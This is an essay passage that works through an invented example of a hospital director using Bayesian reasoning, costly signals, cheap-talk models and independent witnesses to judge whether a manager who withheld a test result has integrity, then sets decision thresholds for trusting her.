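The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a new director takes over the hospital and hears that the manager gave a speech about honesty and then kept quiet about a worrying test result. He considers three explanations. She may have integrity and have followed a principle he doesn't know about, she may be sincere but self-deceived, or she may be a hypocrite. He gives these probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. (He counts shallow sincerity as self-deception, since a shallowly sincere manager would give much the same answers.)

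He asks her about it. She explains her rule about reliable and provisional results, and she seems to mean it. He estimates the probability of such a sincere-seeming account as 0.9 if she has integrity, 0.9 if she is self-deceived, and 0.5 if she is a hypocrite, because some hypocrites would be evasive or unconvincing.

Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.36, 0.36 and 0.10, which add up to 0.82. The new probability that she has integrity is 0.36 divided by 0.82, or about 0.44.

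So her account has raised the probability of integrity only from 0.40 to 0.44. The probability of self-deception has risen by the same amount, and that of hypocrisy has fallen to 0.12. If the director could prove with a perfect lie detector that she was sincere, he could rule out hypocrisy, but the probability of integrity would still be only 0.50. He was as likely to hear this account from a self-deceived manager as from one with integrity, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1.

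Even 0.44 is probably too high. In the lie-detection experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people believed about 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. If the director is no better than they were at telling truth from lies, an impression of sincerity should raise the probability of integrity only to about 0.41.

### Costly acts in other roles

Her account is more useful for what it lets the director predict. He asks whether the rule applies outside the hospital. She says it does, and that people should promptly hear any reliable information that affects them, whoever has to tell them. He writes this down.

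Over the next year, he happens to learn of three things she did. When she was selling her house, a surveyor confirmed it had damp, and she told the buyer, who cut his offer. As treasurer of a choir, she told the members she had lost them a grant by missing a deadline. As executor of her aunt's will, she told her cousins about a savings account they would never have found, and had to share the money with them.

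In each case, her principle required her to speak up, though it was in her own interest to keep quiet. Suppose she speaks up on such an occasion with probability 0.8 if she has integrity, 0.3 if she is self-deceived and 0.2 if she is a hypocrite who thinks nobody will find out. The director's probabilities then change as follows.

| Evidence so far | Integrity | Self-deception | Hypocrisy |
|---|---|---|---|
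| Her silence about the test result | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Her sincere-seeming account | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| One costly act | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Two costly acts | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Three costly acts | 0.95 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |

One costly act is far stronger evidence of the manager's integrity than her account was, because a manager with integrity is about 2.7 times as likely to do it as a self-deceived one. She is about 19 times as likely to do all three.

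If she had instead hidden the damp from the buyer, the probability that she has integrity would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.18. Even after three good acts, one such failure would reduce it from 0.95 to 0.83. With these figures, a failure is somewhat stronger evidence than a success. This partly supports Solomon's view that one act may reveal that someone lacks integrity, while no number of acts can prove that someone has it. But the director needs only enough confidence to make a decision.

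As with averages, this works only if the acts are separate pieces of evidence. The director would learn little more from three acts done in one week, in a fit of remorse, than from one.

Taylor doubted that observers have enough access to the inner condition behind integrity to say, on that basis, that someone has integrity. But the director doesn't have to observe that condition directly, as long as the explanations he is considering lead him to expect different behaviour.

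### A hypocrite who knows someone is watching

The table assumes that the manager didn't expect the director to hear about what she did. Suppose instead that she knew he was watching. A hypocrite would then have a good reason to behave well, so her probability of performing each act might rise from 0.2 to 0.8, the same as for someone with integrity.

Two acts would now raise the probability of integrity only to 0.71, and no number of them could raise it above 0.78. They would gradually rule out self-deception but could not help the director tell integrity from hypocrisy. After a great many acts, the probability of hypocrisy would be about 0.22, slightly higher than at the start.

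The economist Joel Sobel, in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), considers people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. In his models, people can show that they are reliable only through their actions, which gives them a reason to build a good reputation. In some situations, they then benefit from exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to manage a source of secret intelligence, note that a period of building trust typically comes before exploitation in such models. A long run of good behaviour may therefore be what we would see from someone waiting for a bigger prize.

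The director should therefore look for things the manager did before she had any reason to impress him, or in places where she didn't expect him to look. If he meets the buyer of her house by chance, what the buyer tells him is better evidence than if she had named the buyer as a reference. Old letters and accounts are also useful, because she probably didn't write them with him in mind.

### What an act has to cost

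The manager's three acts were persuasive partly because she had to give something up to do them. But a sacrifice is not always good evidence. Sobel explains in *Signaling Games* (2007) that, in the standard models, a costly signal reveals what someone is like because it is easier for some people to send than for others. For example, a company that makes reliable products can afford to offer a warranty, but one whose products often break would lose money on it. If everyone sends the same signal, which economists call "pooling", the observer learns nothing from it.

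Suppose the manager gives a large sum to the hospital's charity. The gift might cost a dishonest manager no more than an honest one, and the dishonest manager might think a good name worth the money. We would learn more if she asked for a nurse to check each evening that she had made her calls to patients, because the checks would do her almost no harm if she had made the calls and a great deal if she hadn't. But if the hospital required every manager to accept these checks, we would learn nothing about her from her agreement, only from the results.

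People can also prove some things outright. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she has at least a certain level of skill by playing. When people can prove how good they are and can't fake it, those with the best records have a reason to show them. Those with the next best records then have a reason to show theirs, so that nobody mistakes them for someone worse, and so on down. Refusing to show a record therefore suggests that it is bad. If the manager has a log of her calls and won't let the director see it, he can reasonably become more suspicious, unless she has a good reason for refusing, such as protecting patients' privacy.

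### When talk is informative

Economists call statements that people can make without expense or penalty "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company with two jobs. One requires high ability, and the other is better done by someone with low ability. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her which job suits her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

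Some cases fall in between. Perhaps Sally wants the company to think she is slightly better than she is, but not so much better that she gets work she can't do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such cases. In the model, the speaker can credibly say roughly where the truth lies, but not exactly, and the speaker's statements are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

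Nearly any manager would want the director to believe she is committed to honesty, so when he asks her whether she is, she is like Sally applying for the better-paid job. He could learn more by asking whether she would rather give patients bad news herself or leave it to a consultant, provided her answer won't affect her pay or reputation. A manager who dreads these conversations would then have good reason to say so. He could also ask how much help she needs with them. She might understate it a little, but if having too little help would hurt her, he can probably believe her when she says "a lot" or "hardly any".

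Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. So the director needn't ignore what the manager says in her own favour, but he should give more weight to an admission that could harm her.

### Stories that fit any act

Suppose the manager had said, "I always do what is best for the person in front of me," instead of stating a rule. She could then justify telling the buyer about the damp by saying that he needed to know, or justify not telling him by saying that he was already anxious about moving. Her account fits both acts, so neither is evidence that it is true.

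Bayes' rule explains why. The probabilities of everything she might do must add up to 1, so an explanation can make one act more likely only by making others less likely. If the rule she gave the director makes it 80% likely that she will tell the buyer, there is only a 20% chance that she won't, so her silence would count heavily against her. Her vaguer story gives the director no reason to expect one act more than the other, so neither would count against her, and he is left with whatever he would have guessed without it.

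This is also why it matters that she stated her rule before the three acts. If she had stated it afterwards, she would almost certainly have given a rule that fitted them, whichever explanation was true.

Exceptions to a rule are harder to judge. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies people whose past actions are public but whose reasons for acting depend on private information. Observers can learn how often such a person does something, but not necessarily what rule determines when they do it. For example, the manager's staff may notice that she delays one result in four without knowing whether those are the provisional results or the unpleasant ones.

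The best exceptions to examine are those her principle requires but her own interests oppose. Suppose a patient begs her for news when she has a provisional result that looks encouraging. She could easily earn his gratitude by telling him, but her rule is to wait. If she waits and accepts his anger, she is probably following the rule. She is more likely to be protecting her own comfort if she makes exceptions only when they spare her an awkward conversation.

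### Independent witnesses

Coherence alone doesn't show that an agent's account is true, though people often defend accounts on that basis. Erik Olsson describes the main problem with this defense in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. A set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and have no connection to reality, and another, equally coherent set can contradict it. The manager's account of herself as a careful woman of principle may be coherent, but so may her critics' account of her as a coward who is good at finding reasons.

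Coherence is more convincing when it comes from separate people. The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared it to witnesses in court, whose agreement can justify a verdict even if none of them would be convincing alone. According to Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, coherence increases our confidence, other things being equal, when the information comes from independent and partially reliable sources. But Poston's *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021) notes that several philosophers, including Olsson, Bovens and Hartmann, have proved that under certain conditions coherence can't make a claim more probable.

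When several witnesses agree, their independence and some reliability both matter. Suppose a nurse, the choir's secretary and the buyer of the house each say that the manager volunteered bad news. The director thinks each report is three times as likely if she is honest as if she isn't. If the witnesses are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If the secretary and the buyer are only repeating what the nurse told them, the combined ratio is still 3. If all three would have praised the manager whatever she had done, each report has a ratio of 1, and the combined ratio is also 1.

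The manager's statements all come from one person, who can make them fit one another. If twelve details in her account agree, the director should give them a weight much closer to the testimony of one witness than to that of twelve.

Witnesses can also be unreliable for the same reason without ever having spoken to each other. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, treats evidence as more varied the fewer possible reasons for unreliability its sources share. Three nurses who all need the manager's support for promotion share such a reason. Bovens and Hartmann had criticized the claim that varied evidence gives stronger support, using a model in which unreliable sources in effect answer at random. Claveau shows that the claim holds if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead. Systematic bias surely describes frightened or loyal colleagues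 better than random answers do.

The director should therefore look for witnesses from different parts of the manager's life. Her brother may be too fond of her and the buyer may resent the damp, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. The witnesses needn't have seen her do the same things, as long as what they saw fits the same principle.

Such witnesses still can't show that the principle is good. People who knew J on the railways, at his sports club and in the army might all have truthfully said that he always did his duty.

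### How much evidence is enough

The director wants to know whether he can stop the nurse's evening checks and trust the manager to make her calls. If she has integrity, he gains the nurse's time. If she doesn't, some patients will wait too long for bad news. The rule for asylum claims works here too, with *L* as the loss if he wrongly trusts her and *G* as the gain he would miss by wrongly doubting her. If *p* is the probability that she has integrity, he should trust her when:

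*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If the loss would be nine times as great as the gain, the probability of her integrity must reach 0.90 before he can stop the checks. It is 0.86 after two acts against her own interest, so he should keep checking, and 0.95 after three, so he can stop. If she knew he was watching, no number of such acts would raise the probability to 0.90, and he would have to look for evidence of what she does when she thinks nobody will find out.

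He needs much less evidence when less is at stake. When she explains why she was late for a meeting, for example, he might lose only a third as much by wrongly trusting her as he would gain by rightly trusting her. The threshold would then be 0.25, low enough for him to take her word even before she had explained her silence about the test result.

The director can also lower the threshold by limiting how much he could lose. If the nurse checked only one evening a week, someone would notice a missed call within days. That might reduce the loss to three times the gain. The threshold would then be 0.75, and two costly acts would be enough.

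### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

One objection is that the director made up his figures. Nobody knows how likely a self-deceived manager is to tell a buyer about damp, and readers may mistake a guess for a measurement when it appears in a calculation.

The main result about sincere accounts doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it would be silly to argue about whether the probability of integrity is 0.86 or 0.84. If a self-deceived manager is as likely to give the account as one with integrity, the account can't help the director choose between those explanations, whatever probabilities he starts with.

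The number of costly acts the director needs to see depends on his assumptions. If he is more suspicious and starts with 0.2 for integrity, 0.6 for self-deception and 0.2 for hypocrisy, the manager's account raises the probability of integrity only to 0.22. Three costly acts then raise it to 0.86 and a fourth to 0.94, so he needs only one more act than before to pass 0.90. If he starts with the original figures but thinks a self-deceived manager would perform each act with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, he needs five acts.

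This last figure is the most doubtful in the example. Someone proud of being honest might make real sacrifices to protect that picture of herself. Casaubon, for instance, would never have cheated his tradesmen. The director should therefore look for acts that self-deceived people would find especially hard. The best might be the manager's accepting that she was less honest than she thought. Suppose he shows her that she delayed eight bad results last year, and she checks the list, agrees and apologizes to the patients. A person protecting a flattering picture of herself would probably avoid doing that.

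The example also leaves out the possibility that the manager has a real commitment to honesty but a weak will, or that she changed her mind for a good reason. If the right explanation is not on the director's list, he can only calculate which of the wrong ones is best. He should reconsider the list whenever she does something that none of his explanations made likely.

### Whether trust should wait for evidence

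A deeper objection is that trusting people differs from testing a hypothesis. A man who hired a detective to follow his wife would not be trusting her, even if he concluded after a month that she was 95% likely to be faithful. When people give us their word, they invite us to rely on them, and it can be insulting to treat what they say as just more evidence.

Some philosophers, whom Barnett calls "credulists", think we can be justified in believing a source before we have any reason to think it reliable. Barnett disagrees. The dispute matters a great deal for how we should treat strangers, but less for the manager, because her silence has already given the director a reason to doubt her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which, once we have a reason to think a source unreliable, we can't remove that reason by relying on the same source. A credulist could accept this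 and still trust most people without checking.

The objection is right that trust can change the person who receives it. If Bernard Williams is right that people's commitments become steadier when others rely on them, the director may help the manager become more honest by relying on her. If he keeps testing her, he may teach her that nobody will believe her whatever she does. Secret tests are worse, because she could reasonably stop trusting him if she found out.

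These are reasons to rely on her, but they don't make it more likely that she already has integrity. The director can count the good his trust would do as part of the gain. If that triples the gain while the loss stays the same, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.75. He could then stop the checks after the second costly act and tell the manager that he is relying on her, while still thinking there is about a one in seven chance that he is wrong.
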